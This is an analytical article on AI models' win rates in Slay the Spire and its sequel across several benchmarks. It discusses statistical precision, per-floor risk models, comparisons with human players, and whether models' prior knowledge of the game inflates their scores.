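Charting these results by date to measure progress would be misleading, because the same model can get much further under a different test setup. On the original game at A0, GPT-4o cleared one floor from bare screenshots, eight with hints and 13 with its own library of actions. In *Orak*, where it read text and made fewer of the decisions, one of its runs cleared 32.

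Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the sequel show the same thing. It won none of ten runs through the two public agents and six of ten with the best version of *AgenticSTS*. The studies also used different characters and game versions. *DemoEvolve* (2026) tested the Ironclad on version 0.103.2 of the sequel, through its own modified interface, while the main tests in *AgenticSTS* used the Silent on version 0.103.1.

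The agent that was winning six games in ten by July played the sequel from text, with written strategy guides. Its record does not contradict Mantell and Stewart's account of how the best models struggled six months before SpireClimb, because a model can struggle on SpireClimb and do much better with that kind of help.

Epoch AI's own scores for older and newer models are a better basis for measuring progress because they come from one benchmark. If the harness, game version and wiki access stay the same, a higher score must come from the newer model or from luck, and more runs reduce the effect of luck.

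Even a shared harness can suit some models better than others. Cheng and colleagues developed their summaries and skills from Gemini's runs, then gave the full package to two other models. With it, Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 14.6 to 26.9 on a score much like the one in *Orak*, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Each model played five runs with the package and five without it, and won none.

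## Win rates on the original game, beside those of human players

Mantell and Stewart give exact win rates on the original game for two OpenAI models. They describe the win rates of the other models in the test, and of the leading models from six months earlier, only in words.

| Model | Release | A0 | A20 with the Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models six months earlier | By about April 2026 | Struggled to win at all | Not given |
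| GPT-6 Astra | About September 3, 2026 | 98% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | By October 14, 2026 | Not given | 20% |
| Other models in the test | Not given | Not given | Almost none |

Mantell and Stewart also write that "frontier models" now win over 90% of their runs at A0. The plural implies that at least one model besides Astra passed that mark. GPT-6.1 Sol is the likely candidate, since a model that wins a fifth of its runs at A20 should rarely lose at A0.

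The release dates are approximate. ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives an ARC-AGI-3 score, so the two probably appeared at about the same time. Epoch AI must have had access to GPT-6.1 Sol before the launch report of October 14.

Stronger models have come out since the launch report, so 20% may no longer be the best that a model can do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 169 for Astra. Epoch AI may have tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which became public one day before the report, after a limited release to partners on September 30. If so, it is among the models that won almost none of their A20 runs.

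### How precise the scores are

Mantell and Stewart don't give the number of runs behind each score, but if Astra's 98% at A0 is simply the share of runs it won, it played at least 40. With 39 or fewer, even one loss would put its win rate below 97.5%, which doesn't round to 98%, and no losses would make it 100%.

The same reasoning applies to the hardest setting. If GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra played the same number of runs there, the smallest number that gives win rates of 20% and 17% is 30. With 30 runs each, Sol would have won six and Astra five, a difference of one run between first and second place.

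With more runs the scores mean more. The table gives the 95% interval, the range of true win rates compatible with the observed one, for several possible numbers of runs. (It uses Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest textbook method for small samples and extreme rates.)

| Runs per model | Interval for GPT-6.1 Sol (20%) | Interval for GPT-6 Astra (17%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% to 37% | 7% to 34% |
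| 100 | 13% to 29% | 11% to 26% |
| 300 | 16% to 25% | 13% to 22% |
| 1,000 | 18% to 23% | 15% to 19% |

A hundred runs each are too few to tell which of the two models is better. If they were equally good, they would differ by three or more wins about 70% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. For someone who started with no opinion about either model, the result would make it only about 70% likely that GPT-6.1 Sol is the better player.

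Epoch AI would need about 2,600 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between win rates of 20% and 17%. Chen and Xie's losing text runs with Astra cost roughly $19 each. At that price, comparing two models would cost about $100,000, and playing from the screen may well cost more.

Developers of small trained programs can do that many runs. Chen and Xie had two versions of their Ironclad program play 2,560 runs each at the sequel's hardest setting. The older version won 12.4% and the newer 15.6%, a gap about as wide as the one between Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Both versions played the same seeds, so Chen and Xie could look only at the seeds that one version won and the other lost. The newer version won 269 of these and the older 187, a split that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. Sharing seeds canceled some of the luck, which reduced the number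 of runs needed by about a quarter.

The gap between the two leaders and the other models at A20 is much harder to explain by chance. If one of the others won 1 of 100 runs, its confidence interval would be about 0.2% to 5%, and a gap as wide as 17 wins to 1 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

At A0, 98 wins in 100 runs would give an interval of 93% to 99% for Astra's win rate. That leaves a wide range of possible loss rates, from one run in 14 to one in 180.

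These intervals cover only random variation between runs. A different harness, game version or choice of characters could change the score by more.

### How one model can win 98% and 17%

To win a run, the player has to survive every floor. If the risk of dying is the same on each floor, *r*, then the chance of surviving 50 floors is (1 − *r*)^50. The risk per floor for a win rate *w* is therefore 1 − *w*^(1/50). An ordinary run in *Orak* ends on floor 50, and a run to the Heart is slightly longer, which barely changes the results.

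| Win rate | Risk of death per floor | Whose win rate it is |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.04% | GPT-6 Astra at A0 |
| 90% | 0.2% | The mark that several models passed at A0 |
| 85% | 0.3% | Top human players at A20, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| 20% | 3.2% | GPT-6.1 Sol at A20 |
| 17% | 3.5% | GPT-6 Astra at A20 |
| 1% | 8.8% | A model that wins one A20 run in a hundred |

A model that dies on only 3.2% of floors still loses four out of five runs, because the risk accumulates over the run.

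At A0, a model that wins 90% of its runs has five times the risk per floor of Astra, which wins 98%. This helps explain how models can have similar win rates at the easiest setting but differ more at the hardest, where two of them win about a fifth of their runs and the rest almost none. GPT-6.1 Sol's risk at A20 is about ten times that of a top human player.

Astra's risk per floor is about 85 times as high at A20 as at A0, even though most Ascension levels add only a modest handicap.

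Small handicaps can add up to this because a player dies only when their health runs out. At A0 a good player usually has plenty to spare, so a little extra damage only lowers the health they finish with, but the same damage is fatal once the spare health is gone.

A simple model makes this concrete. Give each run a margin, meaning how much the player had to spare at the tightest moment, and count a negative margin as a death. Luck spreads the margins of different runs over a bell curve. For a player who wins 98% of the time, the average margin is about two standard deviations above zero (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how far runs stray from the average). For one who wins 17%, it is about one standard deviation below zero. The handicaps and the Heart have therefore cost Astra about three standard deviations in total. If each of the 20 levels took an equal share, 0.15, the win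 rate would fall like this:

| Level | Win rate in this simple model |
|---|---|
| A0 | 98% |
| A5 | 90% |
| A10 | 71% |
| A15 | 42% |
| A20 | 17% |

Only the first and last rows are measurements. The first handicap lowers the win rate by about one point, and a handicap of the same size around A13 lowers it by about six. The actual handicaps aren't equal, and the Heart is added all at once at the end. If the Heart accounts for much of the total added difficulty, a model that didn't have to fight it would do better at the middle levels than the table suggests.

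### The risk is not even

A boss often kills a competent player, but an ordinary early fight against a weak monster almost never does, and a shop can't. The opposite extreme from an even risk would be for all deaths to happen in the big fights at the ends of acts. An ordinary A0 run has three of these, so a 98% win rate for Astra would mean losing each about 0.7% of the time. An A20 run has six, counting the pair of elites and the Heart, so a 17% win rate would mean losing each about 26% of the time.

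Chen and Xie used their trained programs for the sequel to measure the effect of one extra fight. At A9, where a run ends after one final boss, the Ironclad program won 39.3% of its runs. At A10, which adds a second final boss, it won 15.6%. The program for the Regent fell from 30.1% to 12.5%. So about three in five runs that would have won at A9 lost when a second boss followed. Averaging these losses over 50 floors would wrongly suggest a small increase in risk on every floor.

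Some evidence suggests that language models show the same pattern when playing the original game. In the Japanese news article *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, Fujiwara (2026) reports a study in which current models, including Claude Fable 5.1, had great trouble late in runs at the highest difficulty.

A model could always reach the end of the third act and still win only 20% of its runs. This would happen if it won each of the last four fights (two bosses, the elites and the Heart) two times out of three. Winning each of those fights 90% of the time would raise its win rate to 66%, and 96% would raise it to 85%, the estimate for top human players. The win rate alone isn't enough to distinguish this model from one whose deaths are spread evenly through the run, which would have to improve everywhere to reach 85%.

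### What the six-month rise amounts to

Mantell and Stewart, and Ou and Chen (2026), describe the start of the rise in words rather than giving a win rate. Mantell and Stewart say that models had struggled to beat the game at all. Ou and Chen, in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (the launch report under its other title), say that frontier models "could barely beat" it. Both descriptions suggest a low win rate, but perhaps not zero. The leading models around that time included GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. Mantell and Stewart mention all three in a comparison of hacking skills, but don't say which models struggled with the game.

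If the best model in April had won 5% of its runs at A0, its risk of death would have been about 5.8% per floor, nearly 150 times Astra's 0.04%. The 5% is an invented figure, chosen as a win rate that most people would call struggling.

Halving the risk per floor raises the win rate to very nearly its square root. From 5%, repeated halving gives 22%, 47%, 69%, 83%, 91%, 95% and 98%. Seven halvings in six months is fast, about one every 26 days. But the climb from 22% to 83% takes only three of them, so a model improving at a steady rate would seem to go from hopeless to good in less than three months. A jump in the win rate is therefore weak evidence of a sudden jump in skill. A starting point described only in words and one later score aren't enough to tell a steady improvement from a sudden one.

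The square-root rule also applies at A20, where two halvings would take GPT-6.1 Sol from 20% to 67% and a little over three would take it to 85%. The best A20 score could rise quickly if models keep improving at close to the rate in the A0 example. It could also stall, particularly if most losses come from one problem the models haven't solved, such as building a deck that can beat the Heart.

Whatever the results at A20, win rates at A0 leave little room to measure further improvement. A model half as likely as Astra to lose would win 99% of its runs, and it would take thousands of runs to show that it was better.

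Better play may not account for the whole rise. In SpireClimb a model also has to read the screen and click in the right places, and models have improved at that too. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer programs, compared with 65.7% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. A model that misclicks less will survive more floors with the same strategy. But improved clicking is unlikely to explain most of the rise in Slay the Spire, which is very large, because the gain on OSWorld 2.0 is fairly small. The exception would be if the older models were failing at some basic action that the game requires constantly.

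### The estimate for top players

Mantell and Stewart write that top human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the original game's hardest difficulty. They don't explain how Epoch AI arrived at the estimate, who counts as a top player, or whether it covers all four characters.

The figure is a plausible measure of what the game allows, since 8e9f's Amber Eye did slightly better at the same setting, at least with the Ironclad. Whether people achieve it is harder to establish, because the natural evidence is the records that strong players keep of their own runs. These records can overstate a player's skill for several reasons, even when everyone is honest.

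The first is picking the best record after the fact. Suppose 200 players each have a true win rate of 70% and play 50 runs. About three times out of four, the best record among them will show at least 43 wins, or 86%. Using that record to represent top human play would overstate the player's true win rate by about 16 points. Choosing the player first and counting only runs that start afterwards avoids this problem.

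Winning streaks have a similar problem. A player who wins 60% of the time has about a 91% chance of winning ten in a row at some point in 1,000 runs, so a streak like that is weak evidence of a player's average win rate.

Leaving out abandoned runs can also inflate a player's win rate. Suppose a player starts 100 runs and wins 60. If they quit 20 of the 40 losing runs early, because the first few rooms went badly, and don't record them, their win rate becomes 60 out of 80, or 75%. Many players would not consider this cheating, since a run they quit on floor 4 hardly feels like a run. A benchmark that counts every run it starts would give the same player 60%.

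Save and load, the trick Chen and colleagues describe for replaying a fight, can also raise a player's win rate. Suppose a player who reaches the Heart would beat it half the time. If they reload once whenever the fight is going badly, they beat it at least 75% of the time, assuming the second try is no worse than a fresh attempt. The second try should usually be better, because they know what they will draw. A self-reported record therefore means something different depending on whether the player used the trick.

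The choice of character can also affect win rates a lot. Chen and Xie trained programs for five characters in the sequel, and at A10 the Ironclad program won about one run in six, while the Silent program won about one in forty. Human players' win rates probably vary less between characters than the programs' do, but a player's win rate with a favourite character is still likely to be higher than their average across all characters.

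Some biases instead lower human players' win rates. Players often try odd decks for fun, play fast or talk to an audience while they play. A top player trying to win every run might do better than their long-run record.

Even with these caveats, top players are well ahead of the models. If selection has inflated the human figure by 15 points, the true win rate for top players is 70%. Even if GPT-6.1 Sol's true rate is 29%, the top of its range for 100 runs, that leaves a gap of about 40 points, and the model's risk per floor is still more than three times that of top players.

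### Ordinary players

Top players are a tiny fraction of all players. According to Chen and colleagues, SpireBench, a separate study of the original game, found that language models match the average human player but remain far behind experts.

The three human novices in *Orak* averaged 52.9 points at A0. They won at most once among them, because two wins would have given an average of at least 66.7. Three people are too few to establish a typical win rate, but the result fits the game's reputation for being hard for newcomers, and Astra's 98% win rate at the same difficulty is far higher.

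The average player at higher levels is unusually skilled and persistent, because a person can play at A20 only after winning at A19, and so on down to A0. The average over A20 runs therefore leaves out nearly everyone who finds the game too hard.

Win rates in the sequel show how strong this selection can be. According to Chen and colleagues, players of all skill levels who upload their runs win 11% to 20% of them at A10, depending on the character. Mega Crit's count for all players at A0 is 16%. The rates are similar despite ten levels of handicaps because the people who play at A10 and upload their runs are much better than the people who play at A0. The same players would win much less often at A10 than at A0.

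This makes it risky to rank GPT-6.1 Sol's 20% among human players. The average win rate across all players' recorded A20 runs might be close to 20%, but that would put the model level with people who had already won at 20 lower levels. The average owner of the game would almost certainly lose if they started at A20 and had to kill the Heart.

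## How models lose at the highest difficulty

Ou and Chen's headline results for SpireClimb are win rates, and at A20 even the best model loses four runs out of five. A win rate doesn't show where those runs ended or what went wrong. *SpireBench* (2026), a separate benchmark by Scott Lowe and Sander Keemink, had 20 language models play the complete original game, also at A20. According to Chen and colleagues, the best of them match the average human player but remain far behind experts.

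On October 14, 2026, the day of Epoch AI's launch report, the Japanese games site AUTOMATON published Fujiwara's article about a research paper on the game's highest difficulty. The paper tested many models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. They struggled badly late in their runs and died because they put safety first. The paper is very probably SpireBench, which came out the same month and also tests many models at A20.

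Dying late and dying of caution are separate findings, and the first is less surprising than it sounds.

### Why losses come late

Most runs in *Orak* in 2025 ended at or before the first act's boss, so few reached the third act. As models improve, they die later in the run, so late losses are partly a sign that models now survive the early floors.

Good players lose late too. AlphaDefect, the program that Chen and colleagues trained for the sequel, wins about three-quarters of its A10 runs with the Defect. Their percentages imply these counts for 1,500 runs:

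| Part of the run | Runs that reached it | Runs lost there | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the two final bosses | 1,500 | 108 | 7% |
| First final boss | 1,392 | 48 | 3% |
| Second final boss | 1,344 | 193 | 14% |

For this program, the last fight is twice as dangerous as everything before the final bosses combined. It is about four times as dangerous as the boss fight just before it, presumably because the player has already lost health and used potions there.

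The pattern varies somewhat by character. In another set of 1,000 runs per character, the last two bosses caused 68% of the Defect's losses but only 47% of the Necrobinder's. The Silent and the Fool had more trouble early, where the first act's boss caused 13% of the Silent's losses and 15% of the Fool's.

A model that loses mostly at the end may have no special weakness there. A more useful measure is how often it loses the last fights once it reaches them. AlphaDefect, playing the Defect, loses them 17% of the time. If GPT-6.1 Sol reached the final bosses of the original game as often as AlphaDefect reaches its last fights, in 93% of runs, its A20 win rate would imply that it loses 78% of the runs that get that far. Some of this gap comes from the difference between the games, because the original ends with four hard fights and the sequel with two.

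### How caution can lose a run

Avoiding elites is the main way a player can be safer now but weaker later. The player keeps more health but misses a relic each time.

In this example, two players reach the Heart with the same character. All the numbers are invented except the Heart's 800 health. The cautious player has fought only one elite, the marked one that holds the Emerald Key. The bold player has fought five more, losing 30 health and gaining five relics, each of which adds 6 damage a turn. The Heart's attacks grow, so the damage that gets past the player's block is 1 on the first turn, 2 on the second, 3 on the third and so on.

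| | Cautious player | Bold player |
|---|---|---|
| Health at the start of the fight | 80 | 50 |
| Damage dealt per turn | 60 | 90 |
| Turn on which total damage would pass 800 | 14th | 9th |
| Health lost before that turn | 91 | 36 |
| Result | Dies on turn 13, 20 damage short | Wins with 14 health left |

The extra 30 health lets the cautious player survive three more turns and deal 180 more damage. The five relics would have added 390 damage over the same 13 turns.

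The cautious player gets no warning of this in shorter fights. If the same two players, with the same decks and health, had met a boss with only 240 health, the cautious one would have won on the fourth turn with 74 health left, and the bold one on the third turn with 47. Anyone comparing the two runs at that point would probably prefer the cautious one, which would keep looking better until the first fight long enough for the missing damage to matter.

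Fighting elites for relics carries a real risk of dying. But suppose a bold player who survives to the last fights wins them 60% of the time, and a cautious player wins them 20% of the time. Then five extra elites are worth fighting as long as each one kills the player less than about 20% of the time. A player who looks only one fight ahead would never accept that much risk.

The calculation is different at A0, where the last fights are much easier. If the cautious player wins them 95% of the time and the relics raise that only to 99%, the five elites are worth fighting only if each kills the player less than 0.8% of the time. A model that carefully avoids elites at both levels could therefore do very well at A0 and badly at A20, which may partly explain GPT-6 Astra's results. The handicaps also make elites hit harder, so fighting them looks least attractive at the levels where their relics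 matter most.

A player can also be too cautious by healing at every rest site and never upgrading a card, or by saving a potion for an emergency and dying with it unused. Or they can spend so much energy on block that an enemy has time to grow dangerous, as the careful player did in the combat example at the start.

The right choice is less obvious with card rewards. Chen and colleagues write that taking more cards helps a player survive in the short term but often hurts the run later. By that account, taking a decent card is the safe choice on an early floor, but a player who does so thirty times ends up with a deck too large to draw the best cards from when they are needed. The Claude models that played the sequel in March made the opposite mistake, refusing so many cards that they reached the first boss with little more than the starting deck.

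Players can also be too careless with their health. 8e9f describes a trained program that won 90 of 100 runs at A20 with the Heart, but criticises it for preserving its resources poorly in one run and making a weak position worse.

If models that avoid elites lose more often, caution may have weakened their decks, or weak decks may have made them cautious. Players with weak decks are right to avoid elites, because elites would probably kill them. Researchers could find out which explanation is correct by telling a model to fight more elites and comparing its win rate with and without that instruction, preferably on the same seeds. If the instruction doubled the win rate from 10% to 20%, a test on separate seeds would need about 200 runs with the instruction and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

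### Weak decks and weak play

In the example, the cautious player died 20 damage short of killing the boss. One more relic would have raised their damage to 66 a turn, enough to kill the boss on turn 13 with 2 health left. A potion that deals 20 damage would also have been enough. If the player had such a potion and forgot to use it, it is unclear whether they lost because of the route or because of the way they fought.

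Both answers are right, so counting the mistakes in a run's log doesn't settle how much each kind matters. The two kinds also affect each other. Chen and colleagues credit SpireBench with the point that the cards a player adds to the deck determine which moves are available in later fights. A player with no good block card can't block well, however carefully they play.

A better method is to change either the deck or the play and keep the other fixed. Xiao and Yang did this in their 2024 test of boss fights, though with models that are now very old. A stronger deck raised the win rate from under 5% to 65%. People do beat those bosses with the weaker deck, so the models played poorly, but the stronger deck made up for most of their poor play.

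*sts-rl-agent*, a small program that the developer Jialeiv released in 2026, allows a similar comparison over full runs. It plays the Ironclad at A0 in a fast copy of the original game. A tree search plays all the combat, simulating many possible continuations of a fight before each move. Either a set of fixed rules that picks its path at random or a small neural network that learned by playing handles everything outside combat.

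| Who makes the choices outside combat | Average floor reached | Win rate over 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, with a random path | 31.2 | 6% |
| Trained network | 42.5 | 14% |

Better choices outside combat moved the average death from around the second act's boss to the middle of the third act. The win rates are less informative because they come from only three wins in one case and seven in the other. A gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the two approaches were equally good and the runs were independent. The comparison also changes the route and the deck together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Picking a path at random is also a low standard to beat.

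Chen and colleagues instead kept the deck fixed. They took the 241 Defect runs that AlphaDefect had lost to the two final bosses, went back to the moment before the first of those fights, and replayed both fights with new random draws. AlphaDefect played them first on its own and then with the help of a search. A separate program, CombatSolver, also played them, with the unfair advantage of being given every draw in advance.

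| Who played the last two fights | Won, out of 241 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDefect | 98 | 41% |
| AlphaDefect with search | 112 | 46% |
| CombatSolver, knowing the draws | 191 | 79% |

The first row shows how much the draws matter. AlphaDefect had lost all of these runs, but it won two-fifths of them on a second try with the same decks and way of playing.

These runs were also in worse shape than usual, judging by AlphaDefect's results. It beats both final bosses in 83% of all runs that reach them, about twice as often as it did here. Many of the lost runs already had a weak deck, too few relics or too little health.

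CombatSolver failed on 50 of the positions, or 21%. Most of those were probably already lost when the last fights began, although the solver had only two minutes per fight and might have won some of them with more time. The solver could also see the future. A perfect player who couldn't would presumably win between 46% and 79% of the positions, but Chen and colleagues say their test doesn't show how much better play could recover without that foresight.

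They also spent some time on the theory that AlphaDefect's decks were holding it back. They tested it in five ways during the Defect's training:

- They estimated how runs would have gone with a different card and trained the program on the answers.
- They pushed it towards well-known types of deck.
- They had it rank cards by its own estimate of the chance of winning.
- They doubled the share of training examples from outside combat.
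- They rewarded it for having a valuable deck.

None of these produced a gain, and forcing the program into one type of deck made it do 6 to 12 percentage points worse. This is decent evidence that AlphaDefect's deck building was hard to improve, at least by those methods. It is much weaker evidence that language models' deck building is hard to improve, because AlphaDefect learned from the results of billions of decisions in training and has probably stopped making the kind of deck-building mistakes that language models still make.

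Comparing two complete programs is less helpful, even on identical seeds. Chen and Xie ran Spire Mentor, a program that simulates thousands of continuations before each combat move, on the same 400 seeds per character as their own programs, which don't search. Spire Mentor won 8.8% of its runs on average and theirs won 8.2%. These win rates are consistent with the search being nearly useless, but also with it helping a lot and making up for worse decks.

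A complete record of a lost run might not show an obvious mistake. Chen and colleagues compared 15 versions of AlphaDefect, saved at different points late in its training, on the same 1,000 seeds. The versions had about the same average win rate, but on 783 of the seeds some won and others lost. Their runs typically split in an early fight, at a decision where the two best moves looked almost equal. The runs then grew more different until one version won and another died, perhaps 40 floors later.

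Those 783 seeds also show that few runs are unwinnable from the start, at least for a strong player. At most 217 of the 1,000 seeds could have been unwinnable for all 15 versions. The real number must be far smaller, because each version won roughly three-quarters of its runs, and most of the 217 were presumably seeds that every version won.

The replay test would work just as well on language models. A researcher could take the A20 runs that a model lost in the last fights, go back to the start of those fights and let a strong program such as 8e9f's take over. If the program won most of them, the model's combat play would be the main problem. If it lost most of them, the problem would be the deck, relics, potions and health that the model brought to the fight. The test would also directly check the claim about caution, which predicts plenty of health and a weak deck.

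### SpireBench beside SpireClimb

Models are far behind experts on both benchmarks. On SpireClimb, the best model wins 20% of its A20 runs, while Epoch AI estimates that top human players win 85%. But the same model could score quite differently on two tests at the same difficulty, depending on how each is set up.

The definition of a win probably matters most. SpireClimb requires a model to kill the Heart. If a test instead counted a run as won once the model had beaten the third act's two bosses, GPT-6.1 Sol's win rate would rise from 20% to 45%, assuming it lost only in the last four fights of its runs and had the same chance of losing each one it reached. If it had the same chance of losing each of the six big fights it reached, including the bosses of the first two acts, its win rate would rise to 34%. Both figures would probably be a little higher, because the model wouldn't have to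 give up a relic or a rest site for the keys.

The choice of character could matter nearly as much. A model that wins 35% of its runs with the Ironclad and 15% with each of the other three characters averages 20%, but it would score 35% on a test that used only the Ironclad.

The effect of the interface is harder to measure. A model that plays from text can't misread the screen or misclick, so it should do better than on SpireClimb if everything else is equal. But tests usually differ in other ways too, as GPT-6 Astra's 11 losses in Chen and Xie's text test suggest.

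A benchmark's human average also depends on which players it includes, since the average A20 player is much better than the average owner of the game.

A comparison with humans also depends on whether it uses wins or progress through the game, because caution can increase average progress while reducing wins. For example, a player who avoids every risk might always die on floor 50, while a player who takes risks might die on floor 20 in half of all runs and win the other half. If a win counts as floor 55, the cautious player averages 50 floors without ever winning, and the other player averages 37.5.

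## The sequel as a test of prior knowledge

The original game is nearly ten years old, and players have written about almost every part of it. Mantell and Stewart note that models' extensive prior knowledge of the game could affect their scores.

In the earlier fight against an enemy with 44 health, for example, the right play depended on whether the enemy would grow stronger, which a model could have learned beforehand from a wiki.

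A model can't have memorised a whole run, because the seed makes each one different. In the sequel, a seed is ten characters from an alphabet of 34, according to Chen and Xie, which allows about two quadrillion runs. But a model can remember how cards and monsters work, which cards players recommend and how to prepare for the Heart. Human experts rely on the same knowledge, so using it isn't cheating. However, a model that wins mainly by remembering advice may do much worse in an equally hard game that nobody has written about.

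Models do seem to know a lot about the game. METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 could write a text version of Slay the Spire that was mostly playable but somewhat broken, though the model may have looked up some of the details.

For its earlier test on the board game Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI wanted somewhat obscure games, so that models wouldn't know them from training. Slay the Spire, by contrast, is an extremely well-known strategy game.

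### Scores on the sequel

To check how much prior knowledge mattered, Ou and Chen also had models play the sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its runs at A10 on version 0.107.1, compared with 17% at the original's hardest setting.

Mantell and Stewart don't give the other models' win rates on the sequel, and say only that the top models did reasonably well. Chen and colleagues write that the best models won "up to 35%" of runs, so Astra's score was the highest, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which was slightly ahead on the original, didn't beat it on the sequel.

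Chen and Xie designed their own test of Astra using a win rate of 34.7%, which is presumably Epoch AI's figure before rounding. If it is simply the share of runs that Astra won, Astra played at least 49 runs. Of the run totals up to 100 that could produce this rate, only 75 and 95 divide evenly among the sequel's five characters. With 26 wins in 75 runs, the 95% interval for Astra's true win rate would be 25% to 46%.

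### How people do on the sequel

Epoch AI estimates that top human players win about 95% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 85% on the original. Mantell and Stewart don't explain where either number comes from, so the earlier doubts about the 85% also apply to the 95%.

There is better data on less exceptional players. Chen and colleagues took these win rates for single-player A10 runs from Spire Codex, a community database to which players upload their runs:

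| Character | Game version | Uploaded runs | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.111.0 | 27,025 | 19.9% |
| Regent | 0.111.0 | 16,303 | 17.1% |
| Necrobinder | 0.111.0 | 19,028 | 16.4% |
| Defect | 0.111.0 | 15,948 | 14.8% |
| Fool | 0.113.1 | 3,056 | 13.4% |
| Necrobinder | 0.113.1 | 707 | 11.5% |
| Ironclad | 0.113.1 | 1,961 | 10.9% |

Astra's 35% is about twice the typical rate in the table. But both game versions in the table are newer than the one Epoch AI used, which may affect the comparison. The Necrobinder's win rate was about 5 percentage points lower on the newer of the two, either because the game had become harder or because different people were uploading.

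Very few players come close to winning 95% of their runs. Chen and colleagues also looked at players who had uploaded at least 20 A10 runs with the same character on version 0.111.0. Depending on the character, between 0.9% and 5.1% of them had won at least 80% of those runs, for a total of 19 cases out of 667 across the five characters. A player with a true win rate of 95% would almost always win at least 16 of 20 runs, so players that good make up at most about 3% of these frequent uploaders. The real share is probably lower, because a player with a true win rate of 70% would also win at least 16 of 20 about a quarter of the time.

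### Why 35% against 17% doesn't measure knowledge

Astra did twice as well on the sequel as on the original game, even though it should know less about the sequel. Mantell and Stewart's explanation is that the sequel's hardest setting is easier, which is more likely than prior knowledge making Astra play worse.

Measuring the effect of knowledge would require knowing how often Astra would win on the sequel if it had as much knowledge of that game as it has of the original. There are several ways to estimate this from its 17%, and they give very different answers.

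One way is to leave out the pair of elites and the Heart, as in the earlier calculation for GPT-6.1 Sol, because the sequel doesn't have them. This raises Astra's win rate to 41% if it lost only in the last four fights, or to 31% if it was equally likely to lose each of the six big fights.

Another way is to use top players to measure how much easier the sequel is. Their estimated win rate rises from 85% to 95%, so their risk of dying on a given floor falls to a little under a third of what it was. If Astra's risk fell by the same factor, its win rate would rise from 17% to 57%. The bell-curve model from the section on win rates gives a lower figure, 36%. In that model, top players' average margin improves by 0.6 standard deviations, and Astra's is assumed to improve by the same amount.

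| Method | Expected win rate on the sequel |
|---|---|
| Remove two of the last four fights | 41% |
| Remove two of the six big fights | 31% |
| Top players' results, with equal risk on every floor | 57% |
| Top players' results, with the bell-curve model | 36% |

If the 57% prediction is right, not knowing the sequel as well lowered Astra's win rate by 22 points. If 31% is right, it didn't lower the rate at all, and Astra did slightly better than expected. None of the four methods is clearly the best, and the last two also depend on Epoch AI's estimates for people. The bell-curve model would predict 30% for Astra if top players won 93% on the sequel instead of the estimated 95%, and 46% if they won 97%. These players have also had far less practice with the sequel than with the original, so unfamiliarity affects their results too.

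Even a perfect correction for difficulty wouldn't be enough, because Astra wasn't playing an unfamiliar game. The review *Slay the Spire 2* by applied cartography, written after about thirty hours of play, calls the sequel "a pure continuation of its predecessor". Much of the advice for the original, such as fighting elites for their relics, still applies. The Claude models in *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* got further with the Ironclad, whose cards were largely familiar, than with the new Necrobinder.

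Astra may also have read about the sequel itself in training. The game launched on March 5, and ARC Prize published its results for Astra on September 3, which leaves six months for players' writing to reach the training data. There was plenty of it by then:

- tck.mn's *Slay the Spire 2 problem set #1* (2026), a set of written exercises on the game, came out on May 8.
- Webb (2026), in *Slay the Spire 2 Silent Builds Dominate Ascension 10 Meta*, reported on June 12 that PC Gamer had published a guide to the best Silent cards for A10.
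- Spire Codex was online by July, when Cheng and colleagues cited it.

Whether any of this reached Astra depends on when its training data ends. Some of the advice would also have been out of date. According to Webb, a major update in late May reworked cards and enemies for every character and made some earlier strategies less effective.

SpireClimb lets models consult the game's wiki when they play the sequel. A model can look up an unfamiliar monster before planning its turn, so the sequel is more like an open-book exam on new material than a test without any knowledge.

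The shared rules, the guides and the wiki probably all gave Astra a higher score than it would get in a game it knew nothing about. So even if Astra had done exactly as well as expected on the sequel, prior knowledge could still matter a lot.

### What the sequel result does show

The result counts against the idea that Astra won the original only by recalling facts specific to that game, such as its bosses' attack patterns. If it had, it should have done badly against the sequel's different bosses, but it won about twice as often as the people who upload their runs. Mantell and Stewart similarly conclude that the top models' scores on the original didn't come solely from prior knowledge.

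Results from an older model support this. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, before the sequel went on sale, so the model can't have learned from players' guides to the game. It still won six of ten A0 runs in the *AgenticSTS* study by Cheng and colleagues, though their harness supplied facts about the cards and enemies.

Astra has also done well at Earthborne Rangers, a game with much less written about it. According to Epoch AI, it got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Astra presumably found that strategy by playing and reading the rules, although exploiting one very strong card is much easier than playing Slay the Spire well.

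A better test of prior knowledge would compare Astra's win rate with the sequel's two new characters, the Regent and the Necrobinder, to its win rate with the three from the original. The difficulty, the interface and the wiki would be the same for both groups. The characters seem about equally hard for people. On version 0.111.0, players won 17.1% and 16.4% of their uploaded runs with the two new characters, and 19.9% and 14.8% with the Silent and the Defect. If Astra did much worse with the new characters, knowledge of the original would be the natural explanation. About 150 runs with each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true win rates of 40% and 25%.

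### How Chen and Xie tested GPT-6 Astra

In Chen and Xie's text test, Astra played at its maximum reasoning effort, with the same difficulty and game version as in SpireClimb. It had no wiki, and its only memory was its own short notes.

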